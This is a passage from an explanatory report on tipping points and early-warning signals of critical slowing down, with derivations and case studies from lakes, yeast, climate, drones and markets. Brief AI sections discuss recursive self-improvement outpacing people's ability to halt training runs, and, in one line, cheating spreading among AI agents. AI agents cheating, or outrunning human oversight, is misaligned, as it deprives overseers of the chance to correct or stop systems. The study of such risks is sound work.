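| 4 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.13% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 16% |

The slope of this curve never exceeds 0.4 per standard deviation, so the risk is smooth enough for the kind of guarantee that Plaut and colleagues prove. But applying the guarantee would require someone to measure resilience and include it in the description of the situation, which is difficult in practice. Early losses of resilience also look harmless, because a fall from 4 to 3 standard deviations adds only about an eighth of a percentage point to the annual risk, while a fall from 2 to 1 adds more than 13 points. If a thousand companies each cause a thousandth of the damage, each may notice no effect of its own.

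Kasirzadeh does not estimate where the critical thresholds lie. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) offers formulas for such thresholds but no data. In its model, harm is zero until some quantity, such as the computing power used in training, passes a critical value. In the worked example, the system's state then shifts by the square root of the excess. If harm is proportional to that shift, it never jumps, but no finite L bounds how fast it rises near the threshold. The example fits poorly with Perrier's main theorem, which assumes that the shift becomes enormous just past the threshold, where the square root is smallest.

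Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a closely related hypothesis into three claims that researchers could examine separately: that AI causes several distinct harms, that their interaction makes the total much worse than their sum, and that the total is large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales argues only that each claim is plausible enough to deserve study, and deliberately focuses on cases where AI's harms outweigh its benefits.

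The first claim is the easiest to support, because AI-assisted cyberattacks and disinformation already occur. Comparing regions could test the second. If disinformation and unemployment reinforce each other, regions that suffer both should fare worse than the separate effects would predict. Evidence of a threshold would also have to show that shocks of the same size do increasing damage and that the damage outlasts its cause. Institutions that recover fully, or that cope better with each new shock, would count against the hypothesis. Without such tests, the hypothesis is hard to refute, because it also predicts a long period without collapse.

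### AI research that speeds itself up

AI systems that help build better AI systems create another reinforcing feedback loop. Its effect depends on whether each improvement takes more or less time than the one before. Suppose AI's research ability first doubles in one year, and each later doubling takes a fixed multiple of the time the previous one took.

| Multiple | Time for two doublings | Time for ten doublings | Time for any number of doublings |
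|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.1 years | 15.9 years | no limit |
| 1.0 | 2.0 years | 10.0 years | no limit |
| 0.9 | 1.9 years | 6.5 years | under 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.8 years | 4.5 years | under 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.7 years | 3.2 years | under 3.4 years |

If each doubling takes a fixed multiple of the time the previous one took, the type of growth changes when that multiple crosses 1. Above 1, progress gradually slows. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time. Nothing real can double forever, so some other constraint must eventually take over.

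This threshold is hard to see in early data, because the first two doublings together take 2.1 years with a multiple of 1.1 and 1.9 years with a multiple of 0.9. Growth in ability over five years also changes smoothly as the multiple falls below 1. It is 32-fold with a multiple of 1, about 96-fold with 0.9 and about 3,100-fold with 0.82, and it rises without limit only as the multiple approaches 0.8.

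In September 2026, a group that included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist warned of such an acceleration. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that in one of their scenarios, a year's worth of advances takes only weeks. The group estimates that once AI can do research and development at expert level, a single developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They cite the growing share of engineering work that AI does at OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that this point is getting closer.

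The share of research work that AI does is a poor guide to how fast research goes. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their usual pace, research would go twice as fast. With AI doing 90% of the work it would go ten times as fast, and with 99% a hundred times. The slope of this curve grows without limit as the share approaches 100%, so automating the last few tasks adds more speed than automating all the earlier ones. A company could report that AI does most of its research work and still see only modest acceleration.

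The group considers an intelligence explosion far from certain. Olson lists possible obstacles from their paper, including limited computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs. Diminishing returns would raise the multiple in the table, perhaps above 1. Slow training runs would set a minimum time for each doubling. If no doubling can take less than three months, growth with a multiple of 0.7 speeds up for about two and a half years and then settles at 16-fold a year.

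Fast progress may leave people too little time to decide whether to halt a training run or delete a model, though it is not a catastrophe in itself. During the year a government might need to agree on a pause, AI's ability would double if its doubling time were a year, but grow 16-fold if it were three months. As in rate-induced tipping, a level of ability that institutions could handle if it arrived slowly may overwhelm them if it arrives fast.

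## Critical slowing down as a sign of an approaching tipping point

Before some tipping points, a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. A marble in a steep bowl rolls quickly back after a nudge. If one side of the bowl gradually flattens, the marble takes longer to return, and a series of random nudges carries it farther from the bottom. Someone who could see only the marble could still notice the change.

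This makes critical slowing down attractive when nobody knows where a threshold lies. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues argued in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009) that systems as different as lakes, climates and brains should behave alike near certain thresholds, so the same few measurements might help detect an approaching threshold in any of them.

### The fold model

The standard model of such a threshold has one equation:

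dx/dt = r − x²

Here x is the state of the system, and r stands for outside conditions such as rainfall or fishing. When r is above 0, x can rest at two points, √r and −√r. x falls when it is just above √r and rises when it is just below, so √r is stable. The lower point, −√r, is unstable, like the chair's balance point. If a disturbance pushes x below −√r, x keeps falling until something outside the model stops it, such as another stable state.

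As r decreases, the two resting points move towards each other. At r = 0 they meet and disappear, an event called a fold bifurcation. When r is below 0, x falls from any starting value. Raising r back above 0 does not bring x back if x has already fallen past −√r, so the model has hysteresis.

To find how quickly the system recovers, write x as √r + y, where y is a small deviation from the stable state. The equation becomes

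dy/dt = −2√r × y − y²

When the deviation y is small, y² is negligible, and y shrinks exponentially at a rate of 2√r. At r = 1 the recovery rate is 2, and the deviation halves in 0.35 time units. At r = 0.04 the rate is 0.4, and halving takes 1.7 time units. The stable state and the recovery rate both reach 0 at r = 0.

The slope of the stable state √r is 1/(2√r), which is one divided by the recovery rate, so slow recovery is a sign that the state is becoming very sensitive to conditions. As r falls from 1 to 0.04, the slope rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and the same small change in conditions moves the stable state five times as far. However, risk does not necessarily change as steeply as the state.

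### Variance and autocorrelation

The most direct test is to push the system slightly and time its recovery. Scheffer and colleagues note that the push can be small enough not to risk tipping the system. This is rarely practical for a climate or a large ecosystem, so researchers usually rely on the random disturbances that all real systems experience.

Suppose that independent random shocks of strength σ keep hitting the system. Near the stable state, the deviation y then follows

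dy = −k × y dt + σ dW

where k is the recovery rate, 2√r, and dW stands for the shocks. Two quantities that people can measure depend on k.

The variance, v, is the average squared deviation. Shocks add σ² to it per unit of time. Recovery removes 2kv, because a squared deviation shrinks twice as fast as the deviation itself. The two effects balance when

v = σ² / (2k)

The lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between each measurement and the next. If measurements are a time Δt apart, recovery shrinks a deviation to exp(−k × Δt) of its size by the next measurement. The new shocks during that time are unrelated to the old deviation, so the autocorrelation is also exp(−k × Δt).

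| r | Stable state | Recovery rate | Variance, relative to r = 1 | Autocorrelation at an interval of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.82 |

As r falls from 1 to 0.04, variance rises fivefold and autocorrelation rises from 0.14 to 0.67. Much of the increase comes late. If r fell steadily from 1 to 0 over a century, variance would take 75 years to double and 96 years to rise fivefold.

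Variance and autocorrelation can each rise without the system becoming less stable. If the shocks become twice as strong, variance quadruples. Autocorrelation does not depend on the strength of the shocks, but it can rise if they become more persistent, as when storms start to last longer. A rise in both is better evidence of an approaching tipping point than a rise in either alone.

The same pattern appears in less abstract models. Scheffer and colleagues simulated a harvested population and raised the maximum harvest rate from 1 to 2.6, close to the point of collapse. The correlation between successive states rose from 0.76 to 0.90, and the standard deviation from 0.016 to 0.091.

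### What the derivation assumes

The two formulas hold only under certain conditions:

- Conditions change slowly compared with recovery. The formulas describe a system that has had time to settle at each value of r. When Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, heated the air in a tube until it broke into loud oscillations, autocorrelation gave less warning the faster they raised the heating.
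- The shocks are small, and their character does not change. Strong shocks can tip the system before r reaches 0. They also need to be independent of one another, because with some kinds of persistent noise, variance does not keep growing near the threshold, as *Impact of spinning on the early-warning signs in non-Markovian stochastic systems* (2026) points out.
- The present state is gradually losing its stability. Noise-induced tipping needs no such loss, so nothing has to slow down beforehand. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, also review sudden shifts that do involve a bifurcation but come without slowing.
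- Someone measures the right variable. In a system with many variables, recovery slows along one particular combination of them, according to *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025). In the simple ocean model of *The role of edge states for early-warning of tipping points* (2024), the variance of one measurable quantity hardly rose before the circulation tipped.
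- There are enough data. Variance and autocorrelation are statistics, and a short record gives poor estimates of both.

Even if all of these conditions hold, the threshold ahead may be mild, such as the point at which cheating starts to spread among AI agents. An outbreak halves with every wave if each cheating agent converts 0.5 other agents on average, but takes about 14 waves to halve if each converts 0.95. Recovery therefore slows as this average, the reproduction number, approaches 1, even though outbreaks do not jump in size there. Scheffer and colleagues accept that most of their indicators signal a broad class of thresholds, including some that are not catastrophic.

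The needs for slow change, small shocks and enough data conflict. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, derive how long a record has to be before a change in either indicator can be distinguished from chance. If the recovery rate in the fold model has halved from 2 to 1, detecting the rise in variance with 95% confidence takes a window of about 56 time units, roughly 160 times as long as a disturbance originally took to halve. Conditions must stay nearly constant within that window, or the estimate mixes different recovery rates.

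With σ = 0.1, the average time until a random shock tips the system is about 10^15 time units at r = 0.25 but only about 130 at r = 0.04. A system near the threshold can therefore tip while observers are still collecting data.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen worked this out for the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. They fitted a version of the fold model to 150 years of sea surface temperatures and simulated a 110-year approach to the threshold. With a 50-year window, a rise in variance becomes detectable about 47 years before the threshold. In the last 16 years or so, the average wait for a shock to tip the circulation is shorter than the window. The useful period therefore lasts about three decades, if the model is right. A change in autocorrelation takes longer to detect, requiring about 75 years of data at the point where variance requires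 50.

### How researchers measure a trend

Real records are noisy and often drift, so researchers do not simply read the recovery rate off a graph. A typical analysis has four steps:

1. Cut off the record before the shift. Data from the shift itself would raise the autocorrelation and make the warning look better than it was.
2. Subtract a smooth curve, such as a moving average, to remove the trend in the mean. Without this step, a slow drift makes neighbouring measurements alike and raises autocorrelation even if recovery has not slowed. If the curve follows the data too closely, however, it also removes some of the fluctuations that carry the signal.
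3. Calculate variance and autocorrelation within a window that covers part of the record, then move the window forward and repeat.
4. Check whether the results rise over time, usually with Kendall's tau. This statistic compares every pair of windows. It is the share of pairs in which the later window has the higher value minus the share in which it has the lower one.

For example, ten windows form 45 pairs. If the later value is higher in 36 pairs and lower in 9, tau is (36 − 9)/45, or 0.6. Tau is 1 for a steady rise and near 0 when there is no trend.

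Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so one chance fluctuation can affect many of them and produce a high tau. Ordinary significance tests assume independent values, so they overstate the significance of such a result. A better test is to generate many artificial records with similar statistics but no slowing, and count how often they produce a tau as high as the real one.

The length of the window involves a compromise. A long window gives more precise estimates, but it blurs changes and delays the warning.

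### Yeast on the edge of collapse

The clearest demonstration is a laboratory experiment. In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) grew yeast on a sugar that the cells break down outside their bodies. Each cell benefits from sugar its neighbours have broken down, so a dense population thrives where a sparse one dies out.

Every day, the researchers moved a small fraction of each population into fresh solution. At a dilution factor of 750, they kept one part in 750, so a higher factor acts like a higher death rate. They started populations at many densities under eight dilution factors to find the stable density and the critical density below which a population dies out. These two densities moved closer together as the factor rose. At factors between about 500 and 1,600, a population could persist or go extinct depending on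 its starting density. At higher factors, every population collapsed. The researchers therefore mapped a fold by experiment rather than inferring it from a model.

They also tested resilience directly by exposing populations to a high salt concentration for one day. Those at low dilution factors recovered, but those at higher factors went extinct.

To look for warning signals, Dai and colleagues followed at least 46 replicate populations for five days after the populations had settled. Closer to the fold, the standard deviation more than doubled, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose more than fourfold. The autocorrelation time, which measures how long fluctuations persist, rose from less than two days to more than a week.

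These results fit the theory in size as well as direction. The autocorrelation time is one divided by the recovery rate, so the recovery rate must have fallen by a factor of at least 3.5. With shocks of constant strength, the variance should then rise by at least the same factor, and the standard deviation, which is its square root, should nearly double. Another proposed signal, a growing asymmetry in the fluctuations, did not appear.

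The experiment avoids the hardest part of giving a warning. Dai and colleagues held each population at a fixed dilution factor and compared groups at known distances from the fold. They could also pool dozens of replicates, and five days of data from just one yeast population would have shown very little. Someone watching a single fishery has only one population, in worsening conditions, and doesn't know where the fold is.

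### A lake with added predators

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, ran the test outdoors in two neighbouring lakes in Michigan. Small fish that eat plankton dominated one lake, and largemouth bass, which eat small fish, dominated the other. The researchers added 12 adult bass to the first lake in July 2008 and 30 more in June and July 2009. The second lake, which had the same weather, served as a comparison.

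The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the first lake held about 1,280 young bass. The small fish declined, and larger plankton-eating animals became more common. By mid-August 2010, the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar levels of chlorophyll, a measure of the amount of algae.

Carpenter and colleagues measured chlorophyll daily during the summers and calculated the indicators over 28-day windows. They tried windows of 14 to 42 days, but results from those shorter than about 20 days were too noisy. In the summer of 2009 and again in early 2010, variance was at times far higher in the manipulated lake than in its neighbour, and autocorrelation came close to 1. The signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing.

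The warning signals appeared after the change had begun. By the summer of 2009 the new bass were already breeding in the lake, and Carpenter and colleagues describe the transition as under way by then. They did not test whether removing the bass at that point would have stopped it.

The researchers also acknowledge that their conditions were ideal. They changed the lake slowly relative to how fast its plankton respond, measured often, and used a second lake to rule out weather as the cause. Few ecosystem managers have all of these advantages. Still, the experiment shows that the signals can be detected in a whole food web, despite its complexity, and even when nobody knows the exact mechanism of the shift.

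### Eight shifts in past climate

In both experiments, the researchers set out to cause a transition. *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, 2008) instead looked back at eight abrupt changes in the Earth's climate, using data from ice cores and seabed sediments. The oldest was the end of a warm "greenhouse" period 34 million years ago, and the most recent was North Africa's change from savanna to desert about 5,000 years ago.

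Autocorrelation rose before all eight shifts. Kendall's tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.83, with windows half as long as each record. The researchers then used each of three methods to generate 1,000 artificial records per shift. The rises before three of the shifts were very unlikely to be due to chance, and these three had the most detailed data. The combined probability of finding such a set of results by chance was 0.003.

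The individual results are weaker than "eight out of eight" suggests. Dakos and colleagues say that about half of the rises in autocorrelation may well be due to chance. The North African record had only 40 points, spaced almost a century apart, which may be too coarse to capture how rainfall and vegetation affect each other. Every record ended in a shift, so the study could not show how often autocorrelation rises when no shift follows.

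As a check, they applied the same method to three climate models that they slowly drove past a known threshold. Tau was between 0.87 and 0.91, so the method can work on climate data when the record is good and the cause is known. The past shifts therefore make it more likely that the climate has tipping points that it slows down before reaching. They are less useful as a guide to the present. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (2008) explained in a press release about the study that humans are changing the climate too fast to leave a long enough record for this method, although it might work for some faster parts of the climate system.

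### Drones with damaged propellers

An engineered system can produce as many measurements in a minute as an ice core holds for thousands of years. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) flew a small four-propeller drone with material cut from the tip of one blade. An automatic controller constantly adjusted the propeller speeds to keep the drone stable. At around 30% damage, these corrections became unstable and the drone shot upwards out of control. In demanding conditions, this sometimes happened at 15%.

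The main data come from 247 flights of about a minute each, all without a crash. The drone was undamaged in 50 of them, had 10% damage in 105 and 15% in 92. It hovered, flew in circles or followed the corners of a box, and in some flights a large fan blew across its path. At 10% damage, it followed its course almost as well as it did undamaged, so someone watching only its performance would have noticed little.

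The researchers recorded each rotor's speed and analysed it at 500 measurements per second. They removed the trend with a moving average over 0.006 seconds and calculated autocorrelation in windows of 0.6 seconds. They took the median autocorrelation for each rotor in each flight as one reading.

Autocorrelation rose with damage. A random reading from the flights with 10% damage had a 0.59 probability of being higher than a random reading from the healthy flights. At 15% damage, the probability was 0.76. Chance would give 0.5. The result held for many other window lengths, especially at 15% damage.

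The change was reliable across hundreds of flights but small in any one of them. Healthy values centred on about 0.5, and the typical rise was 0.006 at 10% damage and 0.027 at 15%. If the readings followed bell curves of equal width, an alarm set to go off on one healthy reading in ten would catch about 17% of readings at 10% damage and 39% at 15%. Combining readings from several flights would detect damage more reliably. The data may also understate the signal, because they exclude flights that ended in loss of control.

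This is the most practical of the four demonstrations because the method needs no model of the drone and a similar program could run during flight. The method also detected unplanned differences. Damage to the rear rotors raised autocorrelation more than damage to the front ones, probably because the battery is towards the back, which puts more load on the rear rotors.

However, van Beers and colleagues say that the indicator does not show how far away the threshold is. The fold model helps explain why. If dx/dt = r − A × x², the recovery rate is 2√(A × r), so a recovery rate of 0.4 means that r is 0.04 if A is 1, but 4 if A is 0.01. An observer who does not know A cannot tell these cases apart, although one is a hundred times as far from the threshold as the other. Even if the distance were known, the time left would depend on how fast conditions were changing. Scheffer made a similar point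 about the climate in *'Calm before storm' may foreshadow climatic tipping point* (2008). He said that slowing shows that a system is heading for a critical point, but that in practice it can hardly show how close that point is.

The indicator also can't give a warning without a healthy drone for comparison. The researchers chose the window length so that healthy values would centre on 0.5, so a reading of 0.53 means nothing by itself. If the reference drone is already close to instability, it may lose control before its readings shift noticeably. A healthy reference can be hard to guarantee. One motor on the drone in this study ran 5°C hotter than the other three, which suggests that it had a fault before anyone cut a propeller.

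## Tipping points that came without usable warning

In the yeast, lake and drone experiments, researchers deliberately weakened a system's stability and measured a variable that responded. In other cases, systems have tipped with no rise in variance or autocorrelation, or with a rise that came too late to use. Better data would have helped in some of these cases, but in others there was no signal to find.

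### Random shocks

A random shock can tip a system whose stability has not changed. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) argue that nobody can forecast such an event from the system's past fluctuations. They had earlier simulated chance transitions and found that variance and autocorrelation often rose just before them. Drake suggested that forecasters could use this pattern.

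Boettiger and Hastings replied with a simulation of a system that has only one stable state and therefore cannot tip. From 20,000 runs, they selected a few hundred in which the state moved, by chance, about 3.6 standard deviations from its resting point. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before these excursions too. The rise is part of any large excursion, whether or not the system has another stable state.

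The pattern would also appear very late. The average wait for a large excursion grows exponentially with the square of the excursion's size, while its duration grows only with the logarithm of that size. According to these formulas, if the distance to the edge increases from two to four times the strength of the shocks, the wait becomes about 160,000 times longer, but the final excursion takes only twice as long. More frequent measurements would record that excursion in more detail but would not reveal it before it began.

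The climate of the last ice age may be a real example. It changed abruptly 25 times, but researchers have disagreed about why. According to Boettiger and colleagues, Ditlevsen and Johnsen found no slowing before these changes when they examined detailed ice-core data in 2010. They concluded that the climate's own random fluctuations had caused the changes. In 2013, Cimatoribus and colleagues described them as bifurcations instead. If the cause was random fluctuations, no ice core could have contained a warning, but bifurcations may have left a signal that a better analysis could find.

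### Change that outruns the signal

A system can also lose stability in the way the theory assumes, but too quickly for the signal to develop. Lohmann simulated the fold model, dx/dt = r − x², with weak random shocks, and lowered r steadily from 1 to −1 over 15 time units, crossing the threshold at r = 0 halfway through. Across 10,000 runs, variance and autocorrelation rose sharply just before x fell below 0, long after r had passed the threshold.

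Solving the equation without the shocks shows why. At the threshold, x is still about 0.37. If it had kept up with r, it would have reached 0 there, and recovery would have stopped. Small deviations shrink at a rate of 2x, so the recovery rate at the threshold is about 0.75, down from 2 at the start. Variance across the runs has only a little more than doubled by then. x reaches 0 2 time units after the threshold and diverges about 4.6 units after it.

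A doubling of the variance is easy to detect with 10,000 runs, but an observer of the real world has only one record. Lohmann therefore also estimated the indicators from each run separately, in a moving window of 2 time units. The indicators rose much less, even when the underlying trend was known exactly, and less still when the trend had to be estimated within each window.

Denser sampling would not solve this, because Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formula requires a window of about 56 time units to detect a halved recovery rate, and the whole approach to the threshold lasts only 7.5.

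Because of the delay, raising r again can still rescue the system if x has not fallen too far. A warning that comes after the threshold may therefore be useful to people who can reverse the change quickly.

Pavithran and Sujith measured both the delay and the loss of warning time in their heated tube. When they raised the heating power very slowly, loud oscillations began at about 600 watts. When they raised the heater's voltage by 120 millivolts per second, the oscillations began at a power about 470 watts higher. On the fastest ramps, the oscillations started only while the power was being held at its maximum, so the tube's initial quiet at that power did not show that it would remain quiet.

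Autocorrelation gave Pavithran and Sujith a clear signal, but on a fast ramp it left little time to act. They measured the warning time from the moment autocorrelation passed 0.4 to the onset of the oscillations. It was roughly proportional to the ramp speed raised to the power of −0.76, so a ramp ten times as fast left about 17% of the warning time. Variance was of little use at any speed because it rose steeply only at the onset. They recorded the pressure 10,000 times a second, so they did not lack data.

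The second wave of COVID-19 is an example from outside the laboratory. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* reports that most early warning indicators in European countries fell before the second wave, when they were expected to rise. In simulations, the indicators did worse when infections had too little time to settle after the first wave and the second built up quickly. More accurate case counts would not have solved this timing problem.

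### Watching the wrong quantity

In several climate models, according to Lohmann, the volume of water moved by the Atlantic overturning circulation gives no warning before the circulation collapses, even though it clearly distinguishes a working circulation from a collapsed one. Measuring this volume is the obvious way to monitor the circulation.

*The role of edge states for early-warning of tipping points* explains how this can happen, using a classic model with two variables. T is the difference in temperature between tropical and polar water, and S is the difference in salinity, both scaled by their effect on the water's density. The strength of the circulation is T − S. A balance point, like the chair's, lies between the working and collapsed states. As the threshold approaches, random fluctuations grow mainly in the direction of that point, which in this model means that T and S rise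 or fall together. A fluctuation that adds 0.1 to both raises T + S by 0.2 but leaves T − S, the strength of the circulation, unchanged.

As a simulated ocean slowly approached collapse, the variance of T − S doubled. The variance of T + S rose much more, and more steadily, while that of 2T − S hardly changed. An observer's conclusion would therefore have depended on which of these quantities they monitored.

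The variance of a badly chosen quantity can even fall as a tipping point approaches. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* describes a model in which the circulation first stops in one region and later collapses altogether. After the partial collapse, the system lies between two thresholds. As it moves away from the first, the variance of the circulation's strength falls until shortly before the full collapse, so the circulation would seem to be getting safer for almost all of that time.

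The same problem occurs in ecology. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model by Boerlijst and others in which a population of juveniles, adults and predators collapses at a true fold. Variance and autocorrelation rose beforehand only if the random shocks hit the juveniles alone, and then only in the number of juveniles. When equal shocks hit all three groups, neither indicator rose. The right quantity to monitor can also vary between individuals, as in *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder*, where the moods that gave a warning differed from patient to patient.

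Measuring a different quantity would help with misses of this kind, but another century of measurements of the circulation's volume might add nothing. Finding the right quantity usually takes a realistic model of how the system tips, and people had hoped these general-purpose indicators would make such a model unnecessary.

### Sudden change without slowing

Some systems that seemed natural candidates for critical slowing down do not appear to show it. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, examined stock market indexes before major crashes. For the Dow Jones, they studied the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, and ended each record at the market's peak, at least a month before the crash. Before each crash, autocorrelation rose weakly or not at all, but variance rose strongly. Four other indexes,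 two of them European, also showed no slowing.

The theory predicts rising variance without rising autocorrelation if the shocks grow stronger while the recovery rate stays the same. Guttal and colleagues reproduced this pattern by strengthening the shocks in a model that they kept well away from its threshold, and they infer that the crashes happened in the same way. That is plausible, but they did not measure the shocks independently. They also mention another study that found slowing in housing data before the 2008 crash, so stock indexes may have been the wrong quantity to watch. Minute-by-minute prices gave similar results to daily ones, so finer data on the same indexes would not have helped.

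Variance did give some warning. In 115 years of Dow Jones data, Guttal and colleagues found 16 periods in which variance rose very steadily. Five of these preceded the four major crashes, four preceded smaller crises, and no known crisis followed the other seven. The warning started anywhere from about eight weeks before the crisis, in 1973, to more than four years before, in the case of the 2000 crash, so an investor could not have known from the signal when to sell.

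Epileptic seizures were another early candidate for the method. In *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) used recordings from electrodes implanted in the brains of 28 patients to prepare for surgery. The recordings covered 105 seizures over 2,056 hours and came from about 1,650 places in the brain. They compared the four hours before each seizure with the rest of the recording. They also shuffled the intervals between seizures to create 19 sets of false seizure times per patient, and counted a result only if it was stronger for the real times than for every false set.

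About one in seven recording sites passed this test, and most of those pointed to faster recovery before a seizure, not slower. Only two or three patients showed convincing signs of slowing, at 1–2% of the recording sites. The indicators also followed a strong daily rhythm, which could hide a weaker signal.

It is hard to imagine much better recordings of a human brain. Wilkat and colleagues suspect that the assumed mechanism, a gradual loss of stability, is too simple. But they point out that decades of research have identified other predictors of an imminent seizure.

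A system can pass through a true bifurcation while its variance falls. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model by Schreiber in which a prey population swings chaotically from one generation to the next. As predation approaches the level at which the prey die out, their numbers vary less. Autocorrelation does rise, but someone relying on variance alone would conclude that the population was becoming more stable.

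### Misses outside the method's range

Defenders of the method can reply that most of these cases do not count against it, because the theory covers only slow losses of stability. *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence* points out that we should not expect a signal when a large random fluctuation causes the transition.

This defends the theory well, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide whether the absence of a warning means safety. That person needs to know which kind of tipping point lies ahead. Boettiger and colleagues consider it necessary to establish that a system has a fold before using slowing as a warning. Experimenters can do this with yeast, but it is impractical in most natural systems. Pushing the system to see how it recovers is risky too. Lehnertz (2024), in *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions*, points out that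 nobody may know beforehand how large a "small" push is.

The reply also risks being circular. Ditlevsen and Johnsen inferred that random fluctuations caused the ice-age shifts partly because they found no slowing, and Guttal and colleagues reasoned similarly about crashes. If the absence of a signal is enough to exclude a case from the method's range, no missed transition can count against the method. A fair test has to identify the slow losses of stability by other means first.

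### A test on nine lakes

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) attempted such a test in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. They collected long plankton records from nine lakes and classified the changes without using any warning signals. To count as a critical transition, a change had to be abrupt both over time and when plotted against temperature and nutrient levels. Plankton density also had to cluster around two separate values, with some sign of hysteresis. They treated the plant and animal plankton of each lake as separate communities, and only four of the 18 met these criteria. Several others had changed abruptly in some other way.

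They then applied the indicators to the records from before each transition, and to records with no critical transition. They chose the methods for removing trends and seasonal patterns that worked best on the lakes with transitions, so the results should overstate the indicators' accuracy. The most successful approach combined several plankton records and added new data step by step. It classified 59% of cases correctly with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, and the margins of error for both figures included 50%. Even these figures are unimpressive, because 242 of the 286 individual records had no critical transition ahead, so a rule that never gave a warning would have been right for 85% of them.

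Looking at the two kinds of record separately is more informative. The table compares the best all-round indicator, which combines several plankton records, with EWSNet, a machine-learning model built to recognise approaching transitions.

| Method | Data | Transitions it warned of | Other records it correctly gave no warning for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best all-round indicator | monthly | 62% | 49% |
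| Best all-round indicator | yearly | 70% | 52% |
| EWSNet, unscaled version | monthly | 92% | 20% |
| EWSNet, unscaled version | yearly | 88% | 6% |
| EWSNet, scaled version | monthly | 12% | 77% |
| EWSNet, scaled version | yearly | 8% | 97% |

The unscaled version of EWSNet caught nearly every transition because it gave a warning almost every time. With rescaled data, the model hardly ever gave one. EWSNet's developers recommend tuning it to each lake, which O'Brien and colleagues had not done.

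These results weaken the defenders' reply but do not refute it. The indicators did poorly even on transitions that seemed to be of the right kind, but O'Brien and colleagues call their classification a best guess, because only experiments or a detailed model could confirm it. Some kinds of plankton may also show no slowing when the lake as a whole is losing stability.

The data may have been too coarse as well. If an excess of plankton normally halves in two weeks and recovery became four times slower, only about 1% of the excess would be left after a year, so yearly measurements could hardly detect the change. Carpenter and colleagues measured algae in their lake daily and did find a signal. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* still describes shallow lakes as the ecosystems where theory gives the most reason to expect recovery to slow. It also describes a lake whose sediments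 show that it flickered between clear and murky water for years before it turned murky permanently. More frequent sampling might therefore have improved the results for lakes, though it could not have helped with a purely random shift.

### What silence is worth

The absence of a warning is more reassuring when more of the tipping points are of the kind the method can detect. Suppose that 10 of 100 similar systems are about to tip, and that the method warns of 80% of slow losses of stability, misses every other kind of tipping point, and never gives a false alarm.

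If all ten are slow losses of stability, the method warns of eight. Two of the 92 systems without a warning still tip, so the risk for a system without a warning is about 2% instead of 10%. If only five are slow losses of stability, the method warns of four, and six of the remaining 96 systems tip, so the risk is still about 6%. If none are, the risk remains 10%.

Even this example overstates how well the method works. Lehnertz found only a few studies that had detected real transitions in advance with better-than-chance success, and considers the existing techniques suited mainly to bifurcations in systems with few variables. Someone watching a new and complicated system usually cannot tell which of the three cases applies, so the lack of a warning should change their estimate of the risk very little.

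## Warnings that were not followed by a tipping point

A tipping-point detector should be judged on its false alarms, which are warnings given when no transition is coming, as well as on the transitions it misses. A detector that gave a warning every day would never miss a transition, but its warnings would carry no information. People who act on a false alarm waste resources on precautions they didn't need. False alarms also make true ones less useful, because nobody can tell them apart when they sound.

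### Misses against false alarms

Suppose an observer raises the alarm whenever Kendall's tau for the variance, which measures how steadily it rises, is above 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would detect more approaching transitions, but it would also cause more false alarms in stable systems whose variance happened to drift upwards. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting, for every threshold, the share of real transitions detected against the false alarm rate, which is the share of cases without a transition in which the alarm sounds.

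An indicator that does no better than chance gives a diagonal line, because if it catches 90% of transitions, it also gives false alarms in 90% of the cases without one. The area under the curve is the probability that a random case with a transition scores higher than a random case without one. It is 0.5 for an indicator no better than chance and 1 for a perfect indicator. The probabilities of 0.59 and 0.76 for the drones with damaged propellers were areas under such curves.

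Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, objected that proposed warning methods hardly ever came with error rates. They estimated these rates for a simulated population measured 40 times as it approached collapse, for 16 counts of water fleas in a laboratory tank that experimenters were driving towards a crash, and for 121 points from an Antarctic ice core covering one of the past climate shifts that Dakos and colleagues had studied.

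Boettiger and Hastings fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system moving steadily towards a fold. They then used each fitted model to generate 500 artificial records. Because they knew which model had produced each artificial record, they could count how often any indicator was wrong. They compared a rise in variance with a likelihood method, which measures how much better the fold model fits a record than the stable model does.

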